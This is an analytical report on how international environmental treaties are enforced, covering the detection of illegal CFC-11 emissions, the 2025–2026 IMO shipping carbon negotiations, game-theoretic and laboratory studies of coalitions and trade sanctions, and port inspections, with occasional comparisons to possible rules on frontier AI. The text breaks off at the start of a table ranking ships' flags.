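The treaty required every party to stop producing CFC-11 by 2010. Manufacturers had used the chemical mainly to make insulating foam. In May 2018 Stephen Montzka of the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the concentration of CFC-11 in the air was falling only about half as fast after 2012 as before. They estimated that emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes a year, or 25%, although changes in air circulation might account for up to half of the increase. Countries were reporting almost no production, so somebody was probably making CFC-11 secretly.

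The measurements came from remote stations that track the whole atmosphere. A growing difference in CFC-11 levels between the northern and southern hemispheres pointed to a source in the north, but the country could not be identified from the station data. That July the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, reported that 18 Chinese foam companies had told its investigators they used CFC-11.

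In May 2019 Matthew Rigby of the University of Bristol and colleagues traced much of the global increase in CFC-11 emissions to eastern China. Stations on the South Korean island of Jeju and the Japanese island of Hateruma had recorded spikes of the gas, and the researchers used wind models to trace where it had come from. They found that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, mainly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This explained at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. They could not locate the source of the rest, partly because many regions have no suitable stations nearby.

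China announced a crackdown on illegal production. Montzka and colleagues reported in 2021 that global CFC-11 emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, to 52,000 tonnes, close to their 2008–2012 average. A companion study found that emissions from eastern China had also returned to their earlier level. Some emissions continue because old foam and equipment still leak CFC-11 made before the ban.

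Scientists detected the breach and found its main source region without entering a factory. But the first report came about five years after emissions began to rise, and air measurements could not show which companies were responsible, so Chinese authorities had to find and close the plants. The method also depended on the gas surviving for decades and having no natural source.

### Why this case was favourable

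CFC production was concentrated in a few companies. In 1985 the Commission of the European Communities counted 20 producers in Western Europe, Australia, Japan and the Americas outside Argentina, and assumed that they had about 90% of the world's capacity. Governments could limit supply by regulating those companies instead of their many thousands of customers. Frontier AI also has few producers. However, CFC makers could sell their customers a substitute, whereas a company barred from training a more capable model may have nothing comparable to offer.

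American support probably mattered as much as either the number of producers or the substitutes. American industries used about a third of the world's CFCs in 1987, and the US government had already restricted some uses at home. The United States belonged to the ozone coalition, whereas the European coalition in the aircraft disputes faced American retaliation. Without the United States, the trade restrictions would have closed off far less of the world market, and Korea could have kept selling to its largest customers.

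## A negotiation under way: the shipping climate rules of 2025 and 2026

The United States supported the ozone coalition, but since 2025 it has opposed the states that want worldwide limits on ships' greenhouse gas emissions. In April 2025 the IMO committee approved those states' draft rules, the Net-Zero Framework, by 63 votes to 16. By December 2026 the committee still had not adopted them, and governments had begun work on a weaker text.

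The framework would be a new chapter in MARPOL's air-pollution annex. It would cover ships over 5,000 gross tonnage, which emit 85% of international shipping's carbon dioxide, according to IMO (2025). It would set two limits, one stricter than the other, on the greenhouse gas intensity of their fuel, meaning the emissions per unit of energy. Both limits would fall over time. A ship would pay $100 a tonne for emissions between the two limits and $380 a tonne for emissions above the looser one, according to Mondaq's *IMO Net-Zero Framework*.

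Suppose a ship's fuel causes 10,000 tonnes of emissions in a year, when the stricter level allows 8,300 tonnes and the looser one 9,600. The owner would pay a total of $282,000, made up of $130,000 for the 1,300 tonnes between the two levels and $152,000 for the 400 tonnes above the looser one. The payments would go into a fund to reward cleaner ships and help developing countries. The Maritime Executive's *Trump Takes Aim at IMO and the Net Zero Framework* puts the expected revenue at $10 billion to $15 billion a year.

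### Approval in April 2025

The IMO's Secretary-General, Arsenio Dominguez, had indicated that he did not want to push the framework through by majority vote, but Saudi Arabia, which opposed the framework, called for a vote. Approval needed only a simple majority because it circulates a text without adopting it.

Brazil, China, India, Japan and the EU states voted in favour, according to Sea and Job, while Saudi Arabia, Russia, Venezuela and other oil producers voted against. About 25 states abstained, including Pacific islands that had wanted a flat levy on all shipping emissions. The United States did not vote. Its delegation had walked out midweek and urged others to follow, as Carbon Brief's *Nations agree carbon-pricing system to steer shipping towards net-zero* reports.

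The 63 supporters made up 80% of the states voting for or against, well above the two-thirds they would need for adoption. The shipping research group at University College London expected the committee to adopt the rules that October (UCL, 2025). But if only eleven of the 63 had switched sides, the remaining 52 would have fallen one vote short of two-thirds.

### The arguments

The American government calls the framework a global carbon tax that consumers would end up paying. Laura DiBella, who chairs the US Federal Maritime Commission, told a shipping convention that the framework could cost the industry $53 billion to $265 billion a year, according to Ship & Bunker's *US Says IMO Net-Zero Framework "Cannot Be Adopted, Will Never Be Enforced"* (2026). Her estimate is far more than the expected revenue, presumably because it includes what owners would spend on more expensive fuel. The top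 of the range is five times the bottom, so the estimate is a weak guide to the actual cost.

Supporters could correctly reply that the payments are penalties for missing a standard, and that a ship on clean enough fuel would owe nothing. This would not fully answer the American objection, because most ships could not get such fuel in the early years and would have to pay.

Opponents also argue that there is not enough cleaner fuel. Biofuels made up just 1.2% of the fuel that ships reported using in 2025, even after their share had more than doubled in a year (Gao, 2026, *Global shipping emissions talks face hurdles as industry seeks regulatory certainty*). Supporters answer that producers will not invest in cleaner fuels until a rule guarantees them customers.

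The third objection is the lack of consensus. Saudi Arabia, Russia, Iraq, the United Arab Emirates and other oil producers argued in 2026 that any framework should rest on consensus and avoid punitive measures, according to The National Law Review's *IMO Net-Zero Framework* (2026). LISCR reported that supporters considered the text already a carefully negotiated compromise and said guidelines could settle the remaining details. MARPOL does not require consensus, but governments have to enforce the rules on their own ships and in their own ports, so rules adopted by a narrow vote over the opposition of many governments might not achieve much.

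Doubts about the rules extend beyond oil exporters. ENGINE's *Support builds for further net-zero draft discussions* (2026) lists Jamaica, Ecuador, Thailand, Paraguay and Bangladesh among the states that asked for more discussion before adoption. Several governments feared that higher transport costs would raise food and energy prices in developing countries. The coalition might win over these states with money or exemptions, but these would be unlikely to satisfy Saudi Arabia.

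### October 2025: threats, a late bid and an adjournment

Before the October session, the US secretaries of state and transportation, Marco Rubio and Sean Duffy, warned that states backing the framework could face sanctions, tariffs, port fees and visa restrictions on their ships' crews. They also threatened sanctions on individual foreign officials.

On the Wednesday of the session, the United States asked the committee to require explicit acceptance of the framework instead of tacit acceptance. American delegates said this would ease concerns about such a divisive measure and accused supporters of using tacit acceptance to "stifle debate". Denmark, Canada, Australia, Kenya and others defended the usual procedure, according to Lloyd's List's *US tries to hobble NZF with late bid to change acceptance rules*. They said the framework's drafters had assumed tacit acceptance and that nobody had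 questioned it until that day. The World Shipping Council, an industry group, warned that the change could cause uncertainty lasting "years or decades".

China, which had supported the framework in April, appeared to favour explicit acceptance. The committee's chair found that most states wanted to keep the existing procedure, but he referred the question to a drafting group, so it remained open.

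On Friday 17 October Brazil asked for a vote on adoption. Saudi Arabia then called for a roll-call vote on adjourning for a year. According to Seas At Risk's *A year's delay for shipping's decarbonisation*, the IMO's lawyers advised that a procedural motion takes precedence over a substantive one. The committee therefore voted on adjournment first and never reached Brazil's request.

The motion passed by 57 votes to 49, with 21 abstentions (Argus, *IMO meeting fails to adopt GHG pricing*, 2025). It needed 54 votes, a simple majority of the 106 states voting for or against, so it would have failed if four of the 57 had voted against it.

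Greece and Cyprus, which both have large shipping industries, abstained while other EU states voted against the delay, according to Kuehne+Nagel's *IMO to delay Net-Zero Framework vote for one year*. Their votes alone could not have changed the result, but their abstentions made it harder for the EU to appear united. The 2009 court ruling restricts what Greece can propose at the IMO, but it evidently did not guarantee that Greece would vote with the EU.

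### How much the threats explain

China, Russia and the large oil exporters voted for the delay. Several states that had approved the framework in April also voted for the delay, and others, including Japan, abstained. The American threats came between the two votes, and President Trump later told the UN General Assembly that his administration had intervened to stop the framework. The timing makes it likely that the threats changed some governments' votes.

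But it does not show how many they moved. Voting to adjourn also let states avoid a divisive decision, and Seas At Risk points out that states voting for it did not necessarily oppose the framework. *IMO Fails to Adopt and Adjourns for One Year the Net-Zero Framework*, in The Maritime Executive, says many previously undeclared states voted for postponement. Shipping costs could explain the Greek and Cypriot abstentions without any threat. China is also better able than most countries to withstand American pressure, so its change of position probably had other causes.

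Some states returned to supporting the framework in 2026 although the United States still opposed it. They may have begun to doubt that the United States would carry out its threats, or the threats may never have influenced them. Because the committee never adopted the framework, nobody knows whether the United States would have punished the states that supported it, or how long those states would have kept supporting it.

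The case shows that a great power can stall a rule without many votes or ships of its own. It needs to make other governments hesitate, and the two-thirds requirement lowers the number it needs. In negotiations over frontier AI, the United States would have a further advantage, because many of the companies a rule would have to cover are American.

### Counting votes in spring 2026

In March 2026 the United States asked the IMO to drop the framework. At the session that ended on 1 May, nearly 100 delegations spoke about it. UCL counted 59 states that supported the text as the basis for further work, and Ship & Bunker reported that 51 wanted to reopen it to remove the carbon price or weaken the limits on fuel. Twenty-four states supported a rival plan led by Argentina, and seven supported Japan's.

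These figures are approximate. *IMO Net Zero Framework survives assault but adoption remains uncertain* (Schandert, 2026) gives 55 supporters. UCL's breakdown, which appears in World Ports' *The IMO pendulum swings back towards the Net Zero Framework*, does not quite add up. In that breakdown, five states switched back to the framework, ten uncommitted states joined them, two switched away and eleven earlier supporters took no position. Starting from the 49 states that opposed adjournment, those changes give 51 supporters instead of 59.

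The table treats each vote or count as if the same states had voted the same way on adoption.

| Occasion | For the framework | Against | Votes needed to adopt | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| April 2025, approval vote | 63 | 16 | 53 | 10 to spare |
| October 2025, adjournment vote | 49 | 57 | 71 | 22 short |
| Spring 2026, UCL count | 59 | 51 | 74 | 15 short |

The October row probably understates support, since some states that wanted a delay might have voted for the framework itself.

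On the spring figures, opponents could not have passed another motion to adjourn, which would have needed 56 of 110 votes, and supporters could not have adopted the framework. Supporters would have had to win over 15 of the 51 opponents or persuade 22 of them to abstain. Winning with new supporters alone would have been much harder, because they would have needed 102 votes in favour to overcome 51 against.

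Only parties could vote on adoption, and the count does not show how many of the 110 states are parties.

By September, observers thought at least two-thirds of states supported collecting payments centrally and rewarding early adopters, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Concludes Next Round of Net-Zero Discussions Still Divided* (2026). That would have been enough to adopt a rule if the support was real and extended to a complete text, but nobody put the proposal to a vote.

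### Ships registered with the opponents

Even after adoption, parties with 50% of the world's merchant tonnage could block the framework by objecting, which worried supporters in October 2025. Liberia and Panama, which both oppose the framework, run the two largest ship registries and together have roughly 30% of world tonnage. To block it, they would need parties with about another 20% to object with them.

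The United States and the Gulf oil exporters have comparatively small registries, so they could add only a few percentage points. China could add far more, especially if its total includes ships registered in Hong Kong. A blocking objection therefore looks possible but difficult without China. In 2026, China said it backed a framework and made its own proposal for reward payments.

This helps explain why the Americans concentrated on flag states. In December 2026 DiBella told the Financial Times that she had warned major flag states of consequences worth "billions of dollars" if they backed the original proposal (Shah, *US Threatens Shipping Sanctions Over Global Carbon Tax Proposal*). At this stage, using threats to win over one large registry can matter more than using them to win over a dozen states with few ships.

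Opponents could also block the framework with objections from one-third of the parties. If all 51 states that wanted to reopen the text were parties and objected, they would meet that threshold in any treaty with up to 153 parties. But formal objections are rare, and a government that asks for changes in a debate may not be willing to object formally.

### December 2026: no vote and a new outline

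The committee had set aside Friday 4 December 2026 to resume the adjourned session, at which it could have voted on adoption. A week of preparatory talks failed to settle the main disputes, and the committee extended its regular session through that Friday instead of resuming the adjourned one, PortNews (2026) reported.

Dominguez defended the decision, saying that forcing a result at the expense of unity could complicate later work on guidelines, verification and certification. Supporters of the rules could answer that waiting for unity lets the most determined opponents control the timetable. But on the spring figures they would have lost a vote on adoption, and a formal defeat might have done more damage than another delay.

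The session produced a three-page outline of a different package. As Carbon Brief's *Deadlocked UN shipping talks yield compromise text that weakens climate regulations* (2026) explains, the outline replaces the two levels with a single limit that would split into two later. It leaves open when this would happen and how fast the limits would fall. It also includes an idea from Saudi Arabia, Iraq and other states to let companies meet their obligations by investing in projects to clean up shipping instead of paying into a fund. Because these investments could earn a return, a company might profit from missing its target. One delegate told Carbon Brief that "no one really knows how it is supposed to work".

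A few weeks earlier, DiBella had called for a single limit, a review by 2035, voluntary compliance and no IMO fund. The outline starts with a single limit, and governments are considering periodic reviews, but ships would still have to comply, and the dispute over a fund continues. The opponents have obtained part of what they wanted without winning a vote on the substance.

Each concession also risks losing supporters who want stricter rules. Tonga attached a statement of "fundamental concern" to the draft outline, and Tuvalu's minister Simon Kofe said his country might take the matter to the International Court of Justice. Pacific states had already considered the 2025 framework a compromise. If the coalition weakens the text to win over 15 hesitant states but the islands abstain or vote against it, it will lose much of the gain.

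The next committee session is on 8 April 2027, after a week of preparatory talks, according to The Maritime Executive's *IMO Defers Decarbonization Adoption With More Discussions Set for 2027* (2026). Another runs from 11 to 14 October, and the adjourned session could resume the following week. Because of the six-month circulation rule, governments have to finish the text in April, or within days of that session, to adopt it in October. If they do, the rules would enter into force in early 2029, after the usual 16 months. Ships would begin their first compliance period in January 2030.

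### Europe's own rules as a fallback

The EU already charges for some of these emissions. Since January 2024, its emissions trading system has covered large ships of any flag, counting all their emissions on voyages between EU ports and half of their emissions on voyages between an EU port and a port outside the EU. A second law, FuelEU Maritime, has limited the greenhouse gas intensity of ships' fuel since 2025. It started with a 2% cut from the 2020 average and requires an 80% cut by 2050. If the global talks fail, the EU will still have these rules.

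Regional rules also give shipowners a reason to want a global agreement. The German shipowners' association has supported the framework and warned that stricter European rules distort competition, according to cash.ch. The International Chamber of Shipping wants IMO measures to replace regional carbon prices so that owners don't pay twice for the same emissions.

As with tankers and aircraft, the industry wanted a single rule but not necessarily a strict one. On the first day of the December session, 107 shipping organisations warned of a patchwork of regional laws and asked governments for a "pragmatic" alternative that would draw on competing proposals (Schuler 2026, *IMO Carbon-Pricing Deal Appears Headed for Another Delay*). The threat of more regional rules led them to ask for an agreement, but they were willing to accept something other than the framework Europe had backed.

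In September, EU negotiators signalled that they could accept weaker targets and do without a central fund, while the Americans and Saudis largely held their positions, according to Shipping Telegraph's *IMO's Net Zero Framework heads for December as states still divided*. After the December session, the European Commission welcomed the progress without using the words "Net-Zero Framework".

The EU could increase the pressure by expanding its own system. As adopted in 2023, its shipping rules required the Commission to consider charging for more than half of the emissions on voyages between the EU and other countries if the IMO had not adopted a comparable global measure by 2028. This would raise costs on routes to the United States and China. Both governments have reason to expect that retaliation might work again, because the EU retreated over aviation carbon charges in 2012.

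## Models and laboratory experiments on joining and staying out

A government that wants lower emissions from ships can still be better off if only other countries' shipowners pay to reduce them. Economists call this free riding, and it helps explain why few states may join a treaty that many support. A small game with invented numbers shows how strong the incentive to free ride is and how a trade restriction can reverse it.

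### A game with ten states

Suppose ten identical states can join a treaty that limits a pollutant. Complying costs a state $7 billion a year. Each state that complies produces a benefit of $2 billion for each of the ten, including itself. If all ten comply, each gains $20 billion, or $13 billion after costs.

But a state that joins pays $7 billion and gets only $2 billion from its own compliance, so joining leaves it $5 billion worse off whatever the others do. If the other nine comply, it gains a net $13 billion by joining and $18 billion by staying out. Every state faces the same choice, so none joins and none gains anything. Game theorists call this a prisoners' dilemma.

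Now suppose that members restrict trade with outsiders, and each outsider loses $1.5 billion for each member. Assume at first that this costs the members nothing. If three other states are members, a state gets $1 billion by joining and $1.5 billion by staying out, so it stays out. If four are members, it gets $3 billion by joining and $2 billion by staying out, so it joins. Four is the tipping point, the number of members at which joining becomes the better choice for every other state.

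Members would probably lose trade too, especially if outsiders retaliated. If each broken trading relationship costs both sides $1.5 billion, the tipping point rises to seven. The table gives a state's net gain in billions of dollars, first if it joins and then if it stays out.

| Other members | No trade restriction | Only outsiders lose trade | Both sides lose trade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −5 / 0 | −5 / 0 | −18.5 / 0 |
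| 3 | 1 / 6 | 1 / 1.5 | −8 / 1.5 |
| 4 | 3 / 8 | 3 / 2 | −4.5 / 2 |
| 6 | 7 / 12 | 7 / 3 | 2.5 / 3 |
| 7 | 9 / 14 | 9 / 3.5 | 6 / 3.5 |
| 9 | 13 / 18 | 13 / 4.5 | 13 / 4.5 |

With a trade restriction, the game has two stable outcomes. Either nobody joins, or everybody joins and no state loses any trade. But if the restriction cost an outsider less than about $0.56 billion per member, the outsider would stay out even with nine members.

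### Why treaties without a threat stay small

No outside authority can enforce a treaty, so it lasts only if its members prefer to stay in. Economists call such a treaty self-enforcing. Suppose the ten-state treaty has no trade restriction and its members decide together whether to comply. Four members would comply, since each would pay $7 billion and receive $8 billion in benefits. If one left, the other three would each be paying $7 billion for $6 billion in benefits, so they would stop complying and the state that left would lose its $1 billion gain. All four therefore stay. A fifth state would get a net $3 billion by joining and $8 billion by staying out, so it would not join.

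Membership would also stop at four if there were 100 states. This is the pessimistic result of *Self-Enforcing International Environmental Agreements* (Barrett, 1994), which found that such treaties can do little when many countries share a resource. Barrett reached it with two models. One determines the number of members, the terms and the outsiders' behaviour together. In the other, states interact repeatedly, so they can punish a state that stops complying.

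Repetition helps less than one might expect, because the obvious way to punish a member for quitting is for the others to stop complying too. If one of ten members quits, the other nine still gain $11 billion each by continuing to comply, so they would be tempted to forgive it. A state that expected to be forgiven would have less reason to stay. Barrett's second model therefore allows only punishments that the members would not want to renegotiate when they had to carry them out.

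Nordhaus (2015), in *Climate Clubs*, calls this the "small coalition paradox". In his version, states also choose how deeply to cut emissions. A state acting alone counts only the damage to itself, so with ten equal states, each sets its carbon price at a tenth of the level that would be best for all ten together. The stable coalitions have only two or three members. If the ten states form five pairs, the average carbon price doubles, but only to a fifth of that level.

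### Nordhaus's climate club

Nordhaus's remedy is a club whose members set a minimum carbon price at home and put the same percentage tariff on all imports from non-members. He modelled 15 countries and regions, using estimates of each one's trade, losses from climate change and cost of cutting emissions. He tested 44 combinations of carbon price and tariff, with four prices from $12.50 to $100 a ton and tariffs from 0% to 10%.

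Without a tariff, no region joined. When the model started with a coalition of the countries that had binding targets under the Kyoto Protocol, and the coalition had no penalty to use, it fell apart in every simulation. With a carbon price of $12.50 or $25, a tariff of about 2% was enough to bring in every region. At $50, the club needed a tariff of 5% to get more than 90% of the possible gains. At $100, even a 10% tariff did not bring in every region.

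The threat of a tariff weakens as the required carbon price rises, because complying costs more while the damage from the tariff stays the same. At medium tariffs, a club that required a $100 carbon price ended up with a lower average price worldwide than one that required $50, because most regions preferred to pay the tariff. A coalition with a fixed amount of trade pressure can therefore achieve less if it demands a stricter rule.

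In one example, the United States decides whether to join a club of all the other high-income countries, with a carbon price of $25. Without a tariff, it would be $8.2 billion a year better off outside. With a 4% tariff, it would be $44.1 billion a year better off inside.

Most of that change comes from the $36.7 billion the United States would gain as a member from its own tariffs on the remaining outsiders. If it stayed out, it would lose $15.6 billion from other countries' tariffs. The gain from joining depends on the outsiders not retaliating. Without the $36.7 billion, the United States would still be about $7.4 billion better off joining, not counting the harm retaliation would do to American exporters.

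Nordhaus assumes that governments would first amend world trade law to allow the club's tariffs and forbid retaliation. But the amendment would also need consent, and a government that expects to stay outside the club has little reason to give it. He also stresses the danger to the trading system and presents the results as an extended example, not a specific proposal.

The model also covers only one period, so it cannot show whether a club would survive as its carbon price rose. Nordhaus later examined how clubs would work over time in *Dynamic climate clubs* (2021).

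### When outsiders can retaliate

Barrett and Dannenberg (2019), in *Coercive Trade Agreements for Supplying Global Public Goods*, drop the ban on retaliation. They argue that a promise not to retaliate is not credible, because countries refrain from imposing tariffs mainly for fear of facing tariffs in return. Allowing retaliation turns some cases in which every state would have joined back into a prisoners' dilemma. The rest have a tipping point, always at more than half the number of other states.

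Their formula for the tipping point is (*N* − 1)/2 + *c*/(2*t*), where *N* is the number of states, *c* is the net cost of complying and *t* is each side's loss from a broken trading relationship. In the ten-state game this gives 9/2 + 5/3, or about 6.2, so a state needs to see seven members before it joins. If it thinks each of the other nine is as likely to join as not, it expects only four or five to join. Staying out then looks safer, and the treaty could fail even if all ten states want it.

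The European Union's retreats over aircraft noise and aviation carbon, both under threat of retaliation, fit this model better than Nordhaus's.

Retaliation also affects whether the members would carry out their threat. Nordhaus prefers tariffs to most other sanctions because a small tariff can benefit the country that imposes it. An embargo usually hurts both sides, so once a state has refused to join, the members may decide to keep trading with it. In *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement* (2008), Barrett warned that strong trade restrictions may be neither credible nor legitimate. He recommended splitting the climate problem into separate but linked agreements on individual gases.

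### The states that can tip the others

A coalition may not need to persuade every state individually. Heal and Kunreuther (2012), in *Tipping Climate Negotiations*, look for a "tipping set", the smallest group of states whose decision to join would lead all the others to follow. They show that a climate treaty has one under three conditions:

- Joining gets cheaper as more states join.
- Staying out has a cost that does not fall as more states join.
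- Once enough states have joined, staying out costs the rest more than joining.

In an example with ten players, each player that joins gets a payoff equal to the number of others that have joined. Staying out gives player 1 a payoff of 0.91, player 2 a payoff of 1.82, and so on up to 9.1 for player 10. At the start nobody has joined. If player 10 joins, player 1 joins too, because it then gets 1 instead of 0.91. Player 2 can then get 2 instead of 1.82, so it joins, and the rest follow in turn. Only player 10 can start this cascade. It can also reverse it by leaving, since player 9 would then get 8 by staying in and 8.19 by leaving.

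Full membership is not quite stable in this example, although Heal and Kunreuther describe it as stable. Player 10 gets 9 when everyone has joined and 9.1 if it stays out, so somebody would have to pay it slightly more than 0.1 to join and remain. Similarly, the state that can bring all the others into a coalition may be the one that gains most from staying out. A small payment to that state could be worth far more than large payments to states that would have followed anyway.

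Payments can also make an agreement unstable. In an example from Nordhaus, three countries divide $300 by majority vote and agree on $100 each. Two of them can then propose $110 for themselves and $80 for the third. The third can respond by offering one of them more than $110, and any new division can be overturned in the same way. The ozone treaty's fund may have avoided this problem by paying the agreed extra costs of complying instead of dividing up the gains.

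Heal and Kunreuther's best historical case is unleaded petrol. The United States moved first and paid for much of the research on new additives and engines. Japanese and European carmakers that exported there had to make engines for the new fuel, so the main cost left for their own countries was converting refineries. For climate, Heal and Kunreuther thought China and the EU together might form a tipping set, partly because they had made solar power much cheaper. The EU could not be one alone, because it had already adopted climate policies and other countries had not followed.

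### How many members a treaty should wait for

Joining early is risky when both sides lose trade. The first member of the ten-state treaty would lose $18.5 billion if nobody followed. A minimum participation threshold removes this risk, because no member has to comply or restrict trade until enough states have joined.

The best membership threshold for a treaty to take effect is at or slightly above the tipping point. If the ten-state treaty takes effect with seven members, each of the other three gains $2.5 billion by joining, so all ten join. If it takes effect with five, each member loses $4.5 billion and would do better to leave, while the outsiders have no reason to join. The treaty would probably collapse after disrupting much trade.

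A threshold of ten would work in the game because the ten states are identical and each would lose by blocking the treaty. Among real states, it would give each one a veto, so a state that dislikes the rule could stop it and a state that likes it could hold out for better terms. The American proposal in the ozone talks carried this danger because it would have let any country with 10% of production block the treaty.

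A threshold can also help without any trade restriction, but it doesn't bring in every state. Suppose the ten-state treaty takes effect only when seven states have signed, and six have done so. The seventh gains $7 billion by signing, because otherwise nobody complies. But the eighth would get $9 billion by joining and $14 billion by staying out, so membership stops at seven. Reaching seven also requires the first six to give up the treaty if the seventh refuses, although they would each gain $5 billion by going ahead without that state.

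Barrett and Dannenberg argue that the ozone treaty combined a trade restriction with a threshold in roughly the way this theory recommends. They cite Barrett's 1997 model of trade sanctions, in which a ban on trade between parties and non-parties creates a tipping point. They also cite a statistical study by Ulrich Wagner, which found that early adoption by some countries led others to join because of the trade restriction. Wagner's finding is better evidence than the theory alone, though the treaty also offered money to developing countries.

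### Experiments with groups of five

Players in a laboratory do not always recognize the choice that theory recommends. Barrett and Dannenberg (2015), in *Tipping versus Cooperating to Supply a Public Good*, tested whether groups of five would choose a game with a tipping point over a prisoners' dilemma. The groups voted four times, by simple majority, and played five rounds of the chosen game after each vote. In each round, a player handed in a red card to contribute or a black card not to.

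In the dilemma, each player got 10 if all contributed and 5 if nobody did, but a lone free rider got 13. In the tipping game, a player who didn't contribute got 5 whatever the others did. If all contributed, each player got 10 in one version of this game and only 8 in another. The version with the lower payoff represents something like a technology standard, which may be a more expensive way to cut pollution than an emissions limit but gives states a reason to adopt it when others do.

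Every group that chose a tipping game reached full contributions. When that game paid 10, all the groups soon switched to it. When it paid 8, only half did, although switching groups earned more than those that stayed in the dilemma. The groups that stayed had cooperated better in the dilemma than those that switched, which seems to have persuaded them that they didn't need to change. Governments with a moderately successful voluntary agreement could make the same mistake.

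In their 2019 study, Barrett and Dannenberg tested trade threats on 600 undergraduates at two German universities. The students played 25 rounds in fixed groups of five, with 20 groups in each version of the experiment. Each token they earned was worth €0.04. The instructions did not mention trade or public goods.

The groups first played five rounds of a prisoners' dilemma. They then voted four times on whether to link trade to contributions, and played five rounds after each vote. In a linked game, contributors and non-contributors lost their trade with each other. In some groups, trade was worth up to 12 tokens a round, which put the tipping point at three players. In others, it was worth up to 4 tokens, which put the tipping point at four.

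In half of the main groups, a single vote was enough to impose the link on everyone, but players could still choose either card. The other half had a treaty that needed three or four votes to pass, depending on the tipping point. If the treaty passed, those who had voted for it had to contribute for the next five rounds.

| Value of trade and voting rule | Groups that linked after the first vote | Groups that linked after the last vote | Contributions in linked groups after the first and last votes |
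|---|---|---|---|
| High, one vote enough | 80% | 80% | 85%, then 94% |
| High, treaty with three votes | 50% | 95% | 98%, then 99% |
| Low, one vote enough | 100% | 75% | 58%, then 72% |
| Low, treaty with four votes | 40% | 75% | 100%, then 100% |

When one player could impose the link, groups tried it sooner but often failed to coordinate. After 15 of 18 such failures, they kept failing or gave up on the link. Groups with the treaty were slower to adopt the link but did well once they had. When trade was worth little, they earned more on average than groups in which one vote was enough, but the two did about equally well when trade was worth a lot, because the one-vote groups' quick start made up for some of their failures.

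At least half the groups rejected the treaty at first, even though its threshold was meant to make voting for it safe. Groups that needed four votes adopted it less often than those that needed three. This suggests that a higher threshold makes agreement harder, but the value of trade also differed between these groups, so the threshold may not be the only cause.

Contributions under the treaty were nearly perfect, but the rules forced most of the players to contribute. In another version, a majority could adopt the link, but those who voted for it did not have to contribute. Those groups did no better than groups in which one vote was enough to adopt it. A majority vote therefore seems to help little unless it commits the states that vote for the rule.

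### Two dominant states

The trade threat was built into the payoffs, so the students never had to decide whether to carry it out. Nobody could make threats before the vote either, the way the United States did in the shipping talks. The students also had four chances to learn from mistakes with the same partners, which governments negotiating a treaty seldom get. The experiment is reasonably good evidence that people find it hard to coordinate on a rule they would all gain from, but poor evidence on whether a parliament would accept lost exports to punish an outsider.

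The players were also identical, so three votes counted the same whoever cast them. Suppose instead that two of ten states each have 35% of the world market and the other eight have 3.75% each. If the eight small states join, they pass the earlier game's tipping point of seven, but each large state outside loses access to less than half of its foreign market, compared with eight-ninths if all ten states were identical. If one large state also joins, the other loses access to its entire foreign market.

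The two dominant states for a rule on frontier AI would be the United States and China. A coalition of all the other states could still be too weak to get either to join, but winning over one would greatly increase the pressure on the other. Each would have reason to wait, since the first to join would be restrained while its rival was still free.

Differences between states can also make a trade threat backfire. Eichner and Pethig (2015), in *Forging a Global Environmental Agreement through Trade Sanctions on Free Riders?*, modelled two groups of countries that differ in their demand for fuel and the damage they suffer from pollution. For some parameter values, the threat of an embargo stabilised a global agreement that would otherwise have been unstable. For others, it was unnecessary, ineffective or counterproductive.

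Rivalry would change the game further. In the ten-state example, complying costs $7 billion whatever the others do, and every state benefits when another complies. A government that cares about its lead in AI might lose a lot by restraining itself if its rival stays out, but fairly little if its rival joins. The two might then accept a limit that neither would accept alone, provided each could tell whether the other was obeying it.

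## Inspection and measurement records: who obeys

Port officers in Europe and Canada inspected foreign ships 16,474 times in 2025. They found at least one fault in 60% of these inspections, kept the ship from sailing in 688 cases (4.18%), and banned ships from the region's ports 19 times. These figures come from *Port State Control* (2026), a report by the Paris MoU, an agreement under which 27 countries coordinate their inspections.

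Many of the ships fly the flags of Panama, Liberia and the Marshall Islands, which register ships for owners worldwide. These states did not propose Europe's sulphur limits, but their ships have to meet them. Inspection records and measurements of ships' exhaust are the best evidence of whether the ships comply.

### From certificate to ban

The Paris MoU (2026) describes port state control as a way to enforce the rules when a ship's owner and flag state have failed to. An inspection normally goes through these steps:

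1. A shared database gives each ship a risk rating, based partly on its flag's record. Officers normally inspect low-risk ships every two or three years and high-risk ships every five or six months.
2. An officer boards the ship and checks its certificates. Under article 5 of MARPOL, or in full the *International Convention for the Prevention of Pollution from Ships* (1973), the officer must accept a valid certificate unless there are clear grounds to doubt it.
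3. If there are such grounds, or a certificate is missing, the officer inspects the ship in more detail and records each fault as a "deficiency".
4. If the ship would pose an unreasonable threat to the marine environment, the port state must detain it until that threat is gone, though it may let the ship sail to the nearest suitable repair yard. It must also inform the flag state.
5. The members can refuse the ship access to their ports if officers have detained it repeatedly, if it never arrives at the repair yard, or if it leaves while under detention.

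Of the 45 bans from 2023 to 2025, 33 followed repeated detentions, 11 followed a failure to go to the repair yard, and one followed an escape from detention. Officers also have reason for restraint, because article 7 entitles a ship to compensation for undue delay.

Officers can't check a ship's fuel from certificates alone. EU rules require them to inspect a number of ships equal to 10% of those that call each year and to sample the fuel of 40% of the ships they inspect. Mellqvist and Conde (2021) point out in *Best practice report on compliance monitoring of ships* that this is only 4% of the ships that call.

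### No advantage for outsiders

A shipowner gains little by registering in a state outside MARPOL, because the treaty's "no more favourable treatment" clause, article 5(4), covers that state's ships too. Cleaner fuel for a trip from the English Channel to the Baltic and back can cost up to 1 million Danish kroner extra (about €134,000), according to State of Green's *New environmental requirements for ships cut air pollution by half*. Without the clause, an owner might save that money by registering in such a state.

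A ship from a country outside MARPOL may even get a harder inspection, because it has no MARPOL certificate for the officer to accept and the officer has to judge its condition directly. Treaties on ship safety, crew training, hull paint and ballast water contain the same clause, according to RISK4SEA's *1.5 Ships of Non-Parties*. Lo Piccolo's guide on the Bahamas registry's website, *What is the “no more favourable treatment” clause*, explains that the clause protects the ships of ratifying countries from a competitive disadvantage.

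Free riding is harder here than in the ten-state game, because an outsider's ships must also meet the standard to trade with the parties. The threat is also more credible than an embargo, because a port state loses trade only if the ship stays away. But the clause does not affect ships that trade only between non-parties. Nearly all merchant tonnage now belongs to parties, so the clause's main effect is probably to discourage states from leaving or opting out.

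### How flags rank

The Paris MoU ranks flags by their detentions over three years. The ranking that took effect in July 2026 has 40 flags on the white list, 19 on the grey list and 10 on the black list.

| Flag | Inspections, 2023–2025 | Detentions | Detention rate | List |
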